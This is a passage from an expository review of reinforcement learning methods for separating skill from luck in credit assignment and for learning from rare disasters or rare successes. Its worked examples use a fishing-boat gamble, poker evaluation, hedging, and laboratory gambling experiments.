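| Key-to-Door with random apples | Apples worth −8 or 8.2 | Hindsight QCA matched CCA, with steadier results; QCA beat the distributional learner; the ordinary learner failed |
| Key-to-Door with random rewards | A random reward at every step in the middle room | Both QCA versions and the distributional learner succeeded; CCA and the ordinary learner failed |
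| Choosing coloured squares | A bonus of 0 to 5, revealed by a colour in the next room | Hindsight QCA and CCA came close to the maximum score of 9; the ordinary and distributional learners scored about 4.5; QCA did slightly better |

In the second task, the distributional learner succeeded without removing any luck beyond the average, so percentiles can explain only the extra speed of the QCA versions. The third task shows that the percentile of a return can be a poor substitute for seeing the cause. The agent faced many different pairs of squares, so it had to learn a separate distribution of returns for each choice. Once it knew the bonus, it could subtract it to find the better square.

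### Rewards that an action made more likely

The methods so far treat the return as a single total. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, examine each reward separately and ask how much the action changed its probability. For an action a in situation s and a later outcome u, their contribution coefficient is

w = P(u later, given s and a) / P(u later, given s) − 1.

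The denominator averages over the actions the policy might take. The captain's bonus of 110 is equally likely after either choice, so its coefficient is 0 and it does not affect the update. A catch worth 1 is certain after going north and has a probability of one half overall, so its coefficient is +1 for north and −1 for south. The method, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), multiplies each later reward by these coefficients and adjusts the probabilities of all actions, including those the agent did not take. The average update is correct if the coefficients are exact and the outcomes contain all the information needed to predict the reward.

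The definition of an outcome is crucial. An older method, Hindsight Credit Assignment, measured how an action changed the probability of reaching each later state. If the state at the port includes the boat's route, only a northern trip can lead to the state in which a northern boat receives 110, so the learner gives the choice of north full credit for the bonus. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the update is the same as the basic update without a baseline. Detailed states are common because an agent needs detail to choose well.

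They also prove that, for a single decision with a single later reward, defining the outcome as the reward itself gives the least noisy update in the COCOA family. In more complicated tasks, different objects may give the same reward. The outcome then has to identify the object, or the learner will mix up their causes.

Meulemans and colleagues simulated a branching tree of states, calculated the exact coefficients, and varied how much each state revealed about past actions. The older method was as noisy as the basic update when states never overlapped, and became less noisy as they overlapped more. In a version of Key-to-Door, COCOA kept performing well as they increased the distance between the key and the door, while the older method and other standard learners performed worse.

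### Estimating skill and luck together

Pan and Schölkopf build a learning method, Off-policy DAE (Direct Advantage Estimation), on their identity that a return equals average value plus skill plus luck. "Off-policy" means the method can learn from a different policy's trials, such as those recorded in a predecessor's logbook. The method fits the identity to the observed trials by least squares. It requires the skill terms to average zero over the actions of the policy being evaluated, and the luck terms to average zero over the situations that could follow each action.

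One of Pan and Schölkopf's examples shows how this reduces the data needed. Two starting states both lead to a third, where the policy chooses at random between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0, so each starting state is worth 0.5. A learner that averages returns from one starting state has a standard error of 0.5/√n after n trials. Off-policy DAE needs only one trial with each action. If V is the value of the start and A the advantage of the better action, the trials give V + A = 1 and V − A = 0, so V = A = 0.5. One trial is then enough to value the other starting state, because the method has already estimated how much of the return to attribute to the final action. In their simulations with 1,000 random seeds, it converged faster than both simple averaging and temporal-difference learning, which updates each state's value from the estimated value of the next.

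Other off-policy methods often reweight trials by how likely the new policy is to take the recorded actions compared with the old one, or cut a trial short at an action the new policy would have avoided. Reweighting can be very noisy, and cutting trials short wastes data. Off-policy DAE does neither and needs no record of the old policy's probabilities. But it has to estimate the probability of each next situation to keep the luck terms centred on zero. It does this with a neural network that sorts transitions into a limited number of types. Pan and Schölkopf used MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, to show that leaving out such corrections can lead to worse policies.

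### Rewards that no action affects

If some of the reward has nothing to do with the agent, a learner can remove it before training. Trimponias and Dietterich (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards*, set out when this is safe. They divide the state into an exogenous part, which changes in a way that neither the actions nor the rest of the state can influence, and an endogenous part, which the actions may affect. They also assume that the reward is a sum:

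reward = exogenous reward + endogenous reward,

where the exogenous reward depends only on the exogenous part of the state. Its expected total is then the same under every policy. Dropping it lowers or raises the value of all policies by the same amount, so the policy with the highest expected endogenous return also has the highest expected return overall.

The captain's landing bonus is an exogenous reward. In the example of R and S, the season is an exogenous state, but the loss of 200 in rough seasons depends on choosing R, so it is not an exogenous reward. A learner that dropped this loss would wrongly prefer R. Even after dropping any exogenous reward, the learner should keep observing the season, since the best action may depend on it.

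Removing the exogenous reward usually, but not always, reduces noise. The variance of the return is the endogenous variance plus the exogenous variance plus twice their covariance. If the port pays 5 more whenever a poor season for fish makes the catch worth 5 less, the two changes cancel and the return stays steady. Removing the port's bonus would then make the signal noisier. Removing the exogenous reward reduces the variance only when the covariance is greater than minus half the exogenous variance.

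A learner often doesn't know which variables are exogenous. Trimponias and Dietterich developed algorithms that find them when the observations are linear mixtures of exogenous and endogenous variables. The learner then predicts the reward from the exogenous variables and subtracts the prediction. This made learning substantially faster in a range of synthetic problems. How much a learner gains depends on the share of the noise that is exogenous. All of the noise in the captain's case is exogenous, so the captain would need one trip instead of the 1,600 needed with an ordinary baseline.

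### Replaying a trial with different actions

Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment, the method of Li and colleagues, uses a simulator to replay each recorded trial with some of the actions replaced. The replacements come from a comparison policy, usually the learner's current one. While the replay is in the same situation and takes the same action as the original, it reuses the recorded reward and next situation. Once the replay diverges, the simulator draws new ones. If the replay later returns to a recorded situation, it can reuse the record again.

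The contribution of a group of actions is how much the return falls when the group is replaced. Each action's credit, its Shapley value, is the additional fall from replacing it, averaged over all the orders in which the actions could be replaced.

The main test, SkillLuck, uses the task with two branches, where the last action decides the reward on the skill branch and a fair coin decides it on the other. For example, in a version with only two actions, both chosen at random, the agent might enter the skill branch and win a reward of 1.

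| Actions replaced | Average return in the replay | Fall in return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| First | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Last | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Replacing the first action lowers the expected return by 0.25 if it is replaced before the last action and by nothing if it is replaced after, so its credit is the average, 0.125. Replacing the last action lowers the expected return by 0.5 if it is replaced first and by 0.25 if it is replaced second, so its credit is 0.375. The two credits add up to 0.5, the amount by which the win exceeded the average return.

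Suppose the agent enters the luck branch and the coin immediately pays 1. Replacing the first action lowers the average return to 0.75 in either order, so the first action gets a credit of 0.25. The last action correctly gets zero. If the coin pays 0, the first action gets −0.25. Its credit on the luck branch averages zero over the coin, which is lower than the 0.125 for the skilled win. This agrees with the ordering that Li and colleagues report, although a single lucky win still earns the first action twice as much credit as a skilled one.

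The method assumes that chance events are independent for different actions, which also limits how much noise it can remove. Li and colleagues give a one-step example in which the return is 100 times a coin flip, plus 1 if the agent takes the better action. They calculate a credit of exactly 1 with no noise, but this requires the coin to land the same way whichever action the agent takes. Under their replay rule, the coin is flipped again for a different action, unless it counts as part of the starting situation. The method can still cancel noise from other steps, provided the replay is on the recorded path when those steps occur.

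The full version of SkillLuck has 100 steps, and only the first and last actions can matter. In one experiment, each reward includes noise with a standard deviation of 3. With later rewards slightly discounted, the total noise has a standard deviation of about 29, while the skill branch is worth only about 0.45 more than the luck branch. If a replay changes only the last action, the noise from the earlier steps cancels, and the difference in total reward between the original and the replay has a standard deviation of about 4.

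Li and colleagues combined their credits with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, to make φ-PPO. They ran each condition 50 times. A run counted as successful when the probability of the best action stayed above 0.9 for 200 episodes in a row in every situation where the choice mattered. Without noise, several earlier methods did as well as φ-PPO or better. With the noise, φ-PPO did better than all of them, including CCA, QCA and COCOA, and ordinary PPO failed. φ-PPO needed no more than a quarter as many episodes as the others. Each episode took twice as many simulated steps because of the replay, so φ-PPO used at most half as much computation.

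A simpler task has 100 noisy rewards, and only the first action affects the last one. The total noise has a standard deviation of about 66, while the right first action is worth only 0.37 after discounting. φ-PPO succeeded in all 1,000 runs, compared with about 58% for the basic policy gradient and 5% for PPO.

In the Combinatorial Lock, every action matters. The agent must make up to 25 correct choices in a row to earn the full reward, and at each step it can instead take a shortcut that gives about half as much. Li and colleagues gave every learner one successful trial to start with. Only φ-PPO still worked on chains longer than ten steps, and only when it trained most on trials whose actions had large credits. It used 16 replays for each episode, though, so it needed fewer episodes but not fewer simulated steps. It also got worse on the longest chains, because replacing several actions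 at random nearly always breaks the sequence and leaves nothing to compare.

The choice of comparison policy also affects the credits. In a small maze, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to the goal. When the comparison policy acted at random, all 13 steps of the best route received similar credit until the door was open. When it walked toward the goal but ignored walls, the steps after the door received almost no credit, and the credit went to picking up the key, unlocking the door and the steps between them.

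### Correcting scores in poker

Luck also makes it hard to evaluate a finished policy. A strong poker player may lose over thousands of hands. The rules of poker give the exact probability of every card, and *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) uses these probabilities to correct a player's score for luck without changing its average.

They start with any estimate v of how much a position is worth to the player. After each card, they compare the estimate for the new position with its average over all the cards that could have come, and subtract the difference from the player's winnings:

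corrected score = winnings − sum of [v(new position) − average v over possible cards].

The terms in brackets average zero whatever estimate the evaluator uses. A poor estimate removes less luck, but it causes no bias.

Suppose a player has bet everything and will win 100 with probability 0.8 and lose 100 otherwise. The average result is 60, with a standard deviation of 80. If v is exact, the correction turns both outcomes into 60. If v is wrong, with a value of 70 for a win and −70 for a loss, its average is 42. A win then becomes 100 − (70 − 42) = 72, and a loss becomes −100 − (−70 − 42) = 12. The average is still 0.8 × 72 + 0.2 × 12 = 60, but the standard deviation falls to 24, so the evaluator needs about one eleventh as many hands for the same precision as without the correction.

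AIVAT applies the same correction to the random choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows, such as a computer program. It can also average over the other cards the program might have held while making the same bets. Burch and colleagues found that AIVAT could reduce the number of hands needed in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em by more than a factor of ten.

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports a match between the poker program of that name and 33 professional players. AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 85%, which means about 44 times fewer hands were needed for the same precision. Over 44,852 hands, the program's winnings were a little over four standard errors above zero before the correction and more than twenty after it.

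### Rare disasters and the tail

Most of these results come from grid worlds, short chains of choices and games with known rules. CCA, QCA and COCOA don't need a simulator, but they need enough trials to learn which later events are independent of the action, or how likely each result was. Li and colleagues' method needs a simulator that can restart from any point in a trial. AIVAT needs the exact odds. An evaluator who knew R's odds could use AIVAT to turn every result of R into −1.01, but would not need trials.

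Removing luck also does little to make up for missing disasters. Suppose R's disasters come from storms that would sink any boat at sea, and the captain hears about every storm, including those that pass while the boat is in port. A baseline that uses the storms can give the exact difference between R and S on every trial. This halves the variance of the update from 50 to 25, because trials of S now also provide information about R. But the chance that fifty trials include no storm is still 0.605. In that case every update makes R more likely, and the updates contain no noise that would indicate uncertainty. Knowing only whether the season was rough would help even less, since it accounts for only 1% of the variance in R's results.

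All these methods also aim to maximize expected return, and a reward that a learner can safely ignore for that purpose may matter for CVaR. Suppose a fishing company owns a warehouse. One season in ten is rough, and in rough seasons storm damage to the warehouse costs 100, whatever the boats do. The company can choose between two plans. Plan A loses 10 in every rough season and nothing in calm ones. Plan B loses nothing in rough seasons but loses 20 in one of every nine calm seasons, or one season in ten overall.

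| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss without the warehouse | 1 | 2 |
| Average loss with the warehouse | 11 | 12 |
| CVaR, worst 10%, without the warehouse | 10 | 20 |
| CVaR, worst 10%, with the warehouse | 110 | 100 |

The warehouse damage satisfies Trimponias and Dietterich's conditions for an exogenous reward. Plan A is still better by 1 on average when the damage is dropped from the learning signal. But plan A's losses, unlike plan B's, fall in the same seasons as the damage, so plan B has the lower CVaR for the company as a whole. A learner that drops the damage to reduce noise will choose plan A under either criterion. To minimise the company's CVaR, it has to keep the warehouse damage in its signal despite the noise.

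## Simulation experiments on learning from outcomes that seldom occur

A learner with no disasters in its record must learn about them from another source. In simulations, researchers have made disasters artificially common, extracted more information from the worst results that do occur, and used a more frequent signal in place of disasters.

### Making the disaster common

Suppose a simulator of R lets the learner choose how often disasters happen. The learner raises the rate from 1% to 50% and corrects for the change by multiplying each reward by a weight:

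weight = true probability of the result / its probability in the simulation.

Statisticians call this importance sampling.

| Result | True probability | Simulated probability | Weight | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe return | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.98 | +1.98 |
| Disaster | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 | −4 |

The weighted rewards average 0.5 × 1.98 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.01, which is the true value of R. Their standard deviation is 3 instead of 20, so one simulated trial gives about as much information as 45 ordinary ones. After fifty simulated trials, 99% of learners find that R is worse than S, compared with 39.5% after fifty ordinary trials.

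However, the weights include the true rate of 1%, so someone must already know it. If the weights use a mistaken rate of 0.25%, the average will be close to +0.5, however many trials are simulated. Anyone who knows the loss as well as the true rate can calculate −1.01 without a simulator. Importance sampling is most useful when someone knows how often an event happens but not how large the loss will be under a particular policy.

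Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) studied this situation in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*. They assume that rare events happen independently of the agent's actions, and that the simulator lets the learner change only the rate of these events. Their algorithm, REASA, estimates the value of a fixed policy. It keeps running estimates of how much rare events (T) and everything else (U) contribute to that value, and simulates rare events at the rate |T|/(|T| + |U|). For R, T is −2 and U is 0.99, so two thirds of the simulated trials should be disasters. That is the best possible rate for R, but it reduces the standard deviation only from 2.99 to 2.81.

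Their main test was a telecommunications network that joined ten cities with nine links. Each link failed about once in four years, for about 12 hours. The network had no spare routes, so any failure cut off traffic, and an hour of undelivered traffic cost 200 times what the same traffic earned in a day. REASA made each link fail about every 54 days, and its estimate of the network's value settled quickly. An ordinary temporal-difference learner needed much longer to reach the same value. (Frank and colleagues put the natural chance of at least one failure a day at 0.9%, but nine links that each fail on one day in 1,460 give 0.6%. An error of that size in the weights would overstate the cost of failures by almost half.)

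REASA evaluates a policy but does not improve it. Ciosek and Whiteson (2016) extended the approach to policy-gradient learning with OFFER. It learns which conditions to simulate more often by minimising the noise in the policy's updates. OFFER did much better than earlier policy-gradient methods on several tasks with significant rare events.

### Using weak agents to find the failures of strong ones

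A tester who doesn't know which conditions are dangerous can train a program to predict failures, but the program needs examples of failures to learn from. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. After 300,000 training episodes, the humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Collecting enough falls to train a predictor would have taken far longer than training the humanoid.

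The predictor was trained on earlier versions of the same agent, which fell more often. Given a starting position and a stage of training, it estimates the probability of a fall. This can work if, for example, the probability of a fall is the difficulty of the position multiplied by the weakness of the agent. Weak agents then provide many examples of difficult positions. They provide little information about how weak the final agent is, but a tester only needs to rank the positions to find a failure.

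To find a failure, the tester draws many starting positions at random, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails. To estimate the failure rate, the tester runs the agent from risky positions more often and corrects for this with importance weights. Uesato and colleagues also tested a driving agent, with track shapes as the starting conditions.

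| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. The last two give the number of episodes needed for a 95% chance that the estimate is within a factor of three of the true rate. The predictor saves less work in estimation than in search because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first failure.

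The predictor also helped Uesato and colleagues choose between agents. Under random testing, 36 of 50 versions of the humanoid never failed, so a tester had no basis for ranking them. With the predictor, they selected a version that was more than three times as reliable.

All this depends on strong agents failing in the same kinds of situation as weak ones. Suppose R has a 2% disaster rate in rough seasons and, because of a new hull fault, a 0.5% rate in calm ones, for an overall rate of 1.25%. A predictor trained on older boats classifies calm seasons as safe, so the tester simulates them in only one run in 100 and gives each of those runs a weight of 50. In 1,000 runs, about ten are calm, and there is a 95% chance that none of the ten ends in disaster. The test then misses the new fault and gives an estimate of about 1%. Each calm-season disaster that does occur adds five percentage points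 to a test's estimate, which keeps the estimates correct on average.

Uesato and colleagues recommend running random tests in parallel as a safeguard, which at most doubles the amount of testing. Their simulated episodes took little compute, so they could check their estimates against true failure rates, which they established by running 5 million episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. Testers of physical machines couldn't check their estimates this way. A search also finds only failures that the simulator can produce. The driving simulation counted only collisions with walls, so it didn't show how the agent would behave around pedestrians.

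### Learning from the worst results

A learner that wants a good CVaR can apply the policy-gradient method to its worst trials alone. It runs a batch of N trials, keeps the worst fraction τ and uses the best return among those as a threshold. The update is

For each of the worst trials, the formula multiplies (return − threshold) by the rate at which the log-probability of the trial's actions rises with the parameters, then sums these products and divides by τN.

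Suppose a learner chooses between R and S with equal probability, runs batches of 100 trials and uses the worst 5%. About 61% of batches contain no disaster. The five worst trials in such a batch are all of S, with a return of 0, so the threshold is 0 and the policy doesn't change. If the batch has one disaster, the threshold is still 0, and the update is −200 × 0.5/5 = −20, which pushes the policy strongly away from R. This is an improvement on learning from averages, which makes R more likely after every batch without a disaster.

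The advantage disappears once the policy chooses R almost every time. If a clean batch contains only one to four trials of S, their zeros are the worst results and the threshold rises to 1. The update then makes S even rarer, and only a disaster can reverse this decline.

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe two general problems with the method in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It wastes data, because the learner keeps only a fraction τ of the trials, often between 1% and 5%, and discards the rest. The discarded trials are the successful ones, which can lead to what they call blindness to success.

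A maze experiment illustrates this. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The shortest route crosses a zone where, in 20% of trials, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The short route is best on average, but a longer route around the zone has a better CVaR. In the worst 5% of trials in a typical batch, the agent either met a guard or never reached the target. These trials include no successful trips along the longer route, so the agent can't learn to take it.

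Learning can stop completely if many trials share the same worst return, because every trial is then either above the threshold and excluded, or equal to it and multiplied by zero. In the maze, up to 90% of a standard learner's trials ended with the same worst return, without reaching the target or the guard. Greenberg and colleagues prove that a learner in this state is very unlikely to recover. If 25% of trials share the worst return and the learner uses the worst 5% of 400 trials, its chance of recovering within a million updates is less than one in ten million.

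Their remedy, CeSoR, learns from all trials at first and gradually narrows to the worst ones. Meanwhile, it makes difficult conditions more common, for example by adding guards, and corrects for this with importance weights. The agent therefore sees successful behaviour under bad conditions. CeSoR learned the longer route, which the standard CVaR method did not. In a driving task, it also kept a safe distance from the car ahead while being less cautious than the standard method. But like importance sampling, it needs some control over the conditions.

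*Return Capping* (2025) proposes keeping every trial but lowering any return above a cap to the cap. If the cap equals the value at risk of the policy with the best CVaR, maximising the average capped return leads to that policy. For R and S, the best policy is S and the correct cap is 0. R's gains then count as 0 and its disasters still count as −200, so its capped average is −2 and S is better. However, a learner doesn't know the cap in advance, and after a batch without disasters R and S look identical.

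*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) still lists wasted data and vanishing updates among the method's limitations. It notes that researchers often overlook vanishing updates because they assume that returns vary continuously. The returns in R do not vary continuously, nor do those in many tasks that simply succeed or fail.

### Fitting the tail during training

Pérez Mendoza and Godin fit a generalized Pareto distribution to losses above a threshold and train a policy to reduce the CVaR that this distribution implies. An earlier algorithm by Davar, Godin and Garrido (2025) changed each parameter of the policy slightly and recalculated the risk each time, which is impractical for a neural network with thousands of parameters. Pérez Mendoza and Godin hold the threshold fixed and differentiate the formula for CVaR, so a single calculation gives the derivative for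 every parameter.

One experiment tested learning from rare outcomes by simulating a bank that sells an option on a share. The share starts at 100, and if its price is above 140 after 63 trading days, the bank must pay the difference. Each day, a neural network decides how many shares the bank should hold to offset that payment. The price usually moves gradually, but about once in ten years it jumps, typically by about half.

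Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained two networks of the same design on the same simulated prices, one using the ordinary estimate of CVaR for the worst 0.1% of cases and the other using the fitted tail. They then tested both networks on 100,000 new price paths and on 3,000 paths from the 0.1% of markets with the largest option payments.

| Hedging loss | Ordinary CVaR | Fitted tail |
|---|---|---|
| All markets, average | −1.31 | −1.31 |
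| All markets, 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Extreme markets, average | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme markets, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme markets, maximum | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The fitted tail made little difference in general but greatly reduced losses in extreme markets. The gap persisted with training sets of 50,000 to 400,000 paths.

These results do not show that the fitted tail reduced the bank's overall tail risk. In a separate comparison over four training runs, it lowered CVaR faster at first, but both methods ended at about the same level. A policy's worst losses need not occur in the markets with the largest option payments. For example, a bank that holds more shares does better when the price jumps but worse when it falls. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn against reading the figures for extreme markets as an equal reduction in overall risk.

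The learner also had plenty of rare events to learn from. At a rate of one jump in ten years, about 2.5% of the paths contain a jump, which comes to more than 1,200 paths in the smallest training set. Testing used the same price model as training, so the experiment did not cover real jumps that are larger or more frequent than the simulated ones.

### Rare successes

A learner can also pay special attention to its best results. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method, TailRL, for tasks where good answers are possible but rare. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward equals the probability of exceeding a threshold *t*, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. TailRL maximises the average logarithm of that probability instead:

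J = ∫ log P(reward > t) dt.

Because of the logarithm, raising a probability from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising one from 50% to 100%.

In practice, the learner produces a group of answers to the same question. For each reward threshold, it divides one unit of credit equally among the answers whose rewards exceed that threshold. If four answers earn rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1, all four share the credit for thresholds below 0.2, and the best answer gets all the credit above that. Overall, the first three get 0.05 each and the last gets 0.85. The best answer therefore gets 17 times as much credit as each of the others, although its reward is only five times as large.

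Ramasubramanian and colleagues compared TailRL with GRPO and RLOO, two common methods that maximise average reward.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Drawing a box around an object in a photograph | TailRL with 16 attempts per image beat both other methods with 1,024 |
| Finding the shortest path through a maze | All three did well when the starting policy often succeeded; only TailRL learned reliably when it succeeded as rarely as once in 10,000 attempts |
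| Clicking the right place on a screen | TailRL and RLOO did equally well with one attempt; two TailRL models needed only 8 and 4 attempts to match RLOO's success rate with 1,024 |

In the final task, a language model rewrote programs to make them faster. An incorrect rewrite earned a reward of 0, and a correct one earned a reward equal to its speed divided by the original's. Before training, 74.4% of the rewrites were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. When trained with GRPO or RLOO, the model learned to copy the original program, which guarantees a reward of 1. With TailRL, the model made more mistakes but earned an average reward of 2.92. When the model wrote 1,024 versions of each program, the fastest correct one ran 7.7 times as fast as the original on average.

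TailRL thus beat the other methods even on average reward, which those methods were supposed to maximise. They seem to have suffered from the hot stove effect. Most early rewrites failed, so they stopped attempting rewrites and never discovered how good the best ones could be.

A method that seeks rare successes can also accept rare disasters. The rewards of R and S can be rescaled so that a disaster is worth 0, S is worth 200/201 and a safe return from R is worth 1. A learner that maximises TailRL's objective will then choose R in 100 of every 201 trials, although S is better both on average and in the tail. Only R can exceed the highest thresholds, and the logarithm imposes an extreme penalty for never exceeding them. This is reasonable for someone who can generate many programs and keep the best, but not for a captain, who cannot discard the voyages that end badly.

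### Letting a search choose the reward

All these methods still need examples of the rare outcome. The alternative is to learn from something more frequent, like the constructed reward that subtracts 20.1 whenever the boat takes on water. In that example, the size of the penalty had to come from outside the learner's record. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, describe a general way to find such a reward. They distinguish between fitness, which measures the success of an agent's whole life, and reward, which the agent uses to learn during that life. The optimal reward problem is to find the reward function *r* that maximises

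E[fitness of an agent that learns from r],

where the average covers all the environments the agent might live in. Natural selection can be seen as an approximate solution to this problem, with pleasure and pain as rewards. Singh and colleagues used a computer search instead. In one of their simulated worlds, fitness counted only the food an agent ate, but the best reward functions also depended on whether boxes that could contain food were open.

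For the boat, the search could compare rewards that give 1 for each trial and subtract a penalty *c* whenever the boat takes on water. The boat takes on water in 10% of R's trials, so an agent with enough experience will choose S if *c* is above 10 and R if it is below. To find out which choice is better, the search has to compare the fitness of whole lives. Over a life of fifty trials, always choosing S gives a fitness of 0, while always choosing R gives an average of −50.5 with a standard deviation of 141. The search needs about 31 lives of R, with about 16 disasters among them, before their average is two standard errors below zero. This is nearly 1,600 trials, as many as a single learner would need to evaluate R directly.

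The search therefore does not reduce the number of disasters needed, but those disasters have to happen only once. Later agents can inherit the penalty and learn from leaks, which are ten times as common as disasters. But if shipbuilders make boats sturdier, the inherited penalty may be too high, and finding that out requires many more lives.

*Evolved Policy Gradients* (Houthooft et al., 2018) applies the same idea to the loss function. A neural network computes a loss from an agent's recent experience, and the agent adjusts its policy to reduce that loss. An outer search creates many slightly different versions of this network, trains agents with each, and shifts the network towards the versions whose agents earned the most real reward. On several simulated robot tasks, agents learned faster with the evolved loss than with a standard policy-gradient method, but evolving the loss first required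 training many other agents from scratch.

### Earlier warnings and learned fear

A learner can also construct a more useful signal from its own experience. RUDDER, a method by Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2018), trains a network to predict the final return from the events so far, and the learner immediately receives any change in that prediction as a reward. With an accurate network, the learner would lose 18.09, the fall in expected return, as soon as the boat took on water. The total reward and the best policy stay the same.

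This shortens the delay between an action and its consequences, but disasters remain just as rare. After fifty voyages without a disaster, the network has trained on about five in which the boat took on water and returned safely. It predicts a return of 1 both before and after the boat takes on water, so the learner receives no penalty.

Lipton and colleagues (2016) address a different problem in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. A neural network that learns to avoid a catastrophe stops collecting examples of it. As new experience replaces the old, the network may forget the danger and repeat the mistake. To prevent this, they train a second network to estimate the probability that a situation is within a few steps of a catastrophe. The learner multiplies this probability by a constant, called the fear factor, and subtracts the result from its reward.

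The fear penalty can also discourage good policies. Suppose the best policy enters dangerous situations in 10% of trials, the fear factor is 50, and each trial incurs at most one penalty. The penalty then lowers this policy's apparent value by at most 5, so the learner may choose another policy that is worse by up to that amount. The second network also needs examples of catastrophes. It can keep the learner from forgetting a disaster that has already happened, but it cannot predict one that has never appeared in the data. A learner could train it on the failures of weaker agents, as Uesato and colleagues did, if those agents fail in similar ways.

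### Slow losses that correct fast ones

A proxy signal can be wrong even after it has worked well for a long time. Gwern argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that a fast but fallible signal (the inner loss) needs correction from a slow one that measures what finally matters (the outer loss). A company can use the number of daily users as an inner loss, but eventually it has to make a profit or go bankrupt. A company could learn little from bankruptcy alone, which provides one bit of information about millions or billions of decisions.

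His main experimental example is a study by Jaderberg and colleagues (2018) of agents that played capture the flag in a video game. Each agent learned from internal rewards for events such as capturing a flag. An outer process used match results to replace weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones, and it copied and altered their internal rewards too. An agent that collected points but lost matches would therefore tend to disappear. But every match produced a result, so feedback for the outer loss was not rare. The experiment shows that an outer loss can correct a proxy, but not that it can do so when it depends on an event that almost never happens.

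Gwern also applies the argument to pain. People who cannot feel pain, either from birth or because of leprosy or diabetes, repeatedly injure themselves. The surgeon Paul Brand spent years developing gloves and socks that would warn these patients of dangerous pressure or heat. The patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When the devices gave electric shocks instead, patients switched them off, did the dangerous thing and switched them on again. Gwern concludes that pain works because people cannot simply turn it off.

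That is a useful condition for any proxy meant to restrain a learner, but pain is a proxy for damage to the body, not a direct measure of survival. Chronic pain can continue when it no longer serves a purpose. Natural selection had to calibrate pain over many generations.

The outer loss also needs something to select. Gwern points out that companies vary and fail but cannot copy themselves accurately, which he thinks explains why they improve so little over time. Selection is slow even when copying is easy. In one comparison he cites, an evolutionary method needed three to ten times as much data as policy-gradient methods. Selection among captains also requires that some survive, so a fleet cannot learn this way from a disaster that would destroy all of it.

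### What the link costs

A learner that uses leaks as a proxy for disasters still faces much of the rarity problem, because it must learn how often leaks end in disaster. The true share is one in ten, and R breaks even at about one in twenty. Showing that the share is above break-even by two standard errors requires about 143 leaks, including 14 disasters. Observing that many leaks takes about 1,430 ordinary voyages, compared with 1,570 for evaluating R directly, so the proxy saves little unless someone else has already estimated the share.

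There are two ways to reduce the number of voyages needed. First, an engineer can make the rare event common by deliberately flooding boats in a test tank, which takes 143 tests instead of 1,430 voyages. This works only if boats in the tank behave like boats at sea.

The other way is to pool experience. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* proves that, for processes with a finite number of states, a form of temporal-difference learning can estimate rare-event quantities far more efficiently than averaging complete trials. Suppose captains make 100 voyages to each of ten fishing grounds, and every ground has the same risks as R. Each ground then has one disaster on average, so an estimate based on its own disasters has a standard error of about 100% of the true rate. A learner can instead multiply the ground's own leak rate, based on about ten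 leaks, by the share of leaks that ended in disaster across all ten grounds, based on about 100 leaks, which reduces the standard error to about 42% of the true rate.

Pooling assumes that the chance of disaster after a leak does not depend on how or where the leak happened. If a leak is more likely to sink a boat in a storm than in calm water, and the record omits the weather, the pooled figure will be too low for stormy grounds and too high for calm ones.

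## Laboratory experiments with people

Psychologists use small gambles, usually for real money, to study how people learn about rare losses. Simulations can't show this because a simulated learner follows its program. In the experiments, psychologists set the odds and record everything each person sees, so they can check whether a bad choice came from misleading outcomes or from how the person used them.

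### Sampling the odds instead of reading them

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004), 100 students in Haifa chose between two gambles. Half the students read the payoffs and their probabilities. The others saw two buttons on a screen, one for each gamble, and each click showed a random payoff from that button's gamble. They could click as often as they liked at no cost before choosing one gamble to play for real, at two cents a point. Each student faced three of six problems, so every percentage below comes from 25 people.

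| Option with the higher expected value | Alternative | Chose the first option after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Certain loss of 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Certain loss of 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
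| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |

The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. Students who read the odds chose as if the rare payoff were more likely than it was, while students who sampled chose as if it were less likely. Researchers call this difference the description-experience gap. In the third problem, which is the closest to the choice between R and S, 72% of the samplers accepted the risk of losing 32, compared with 36% of the readers.

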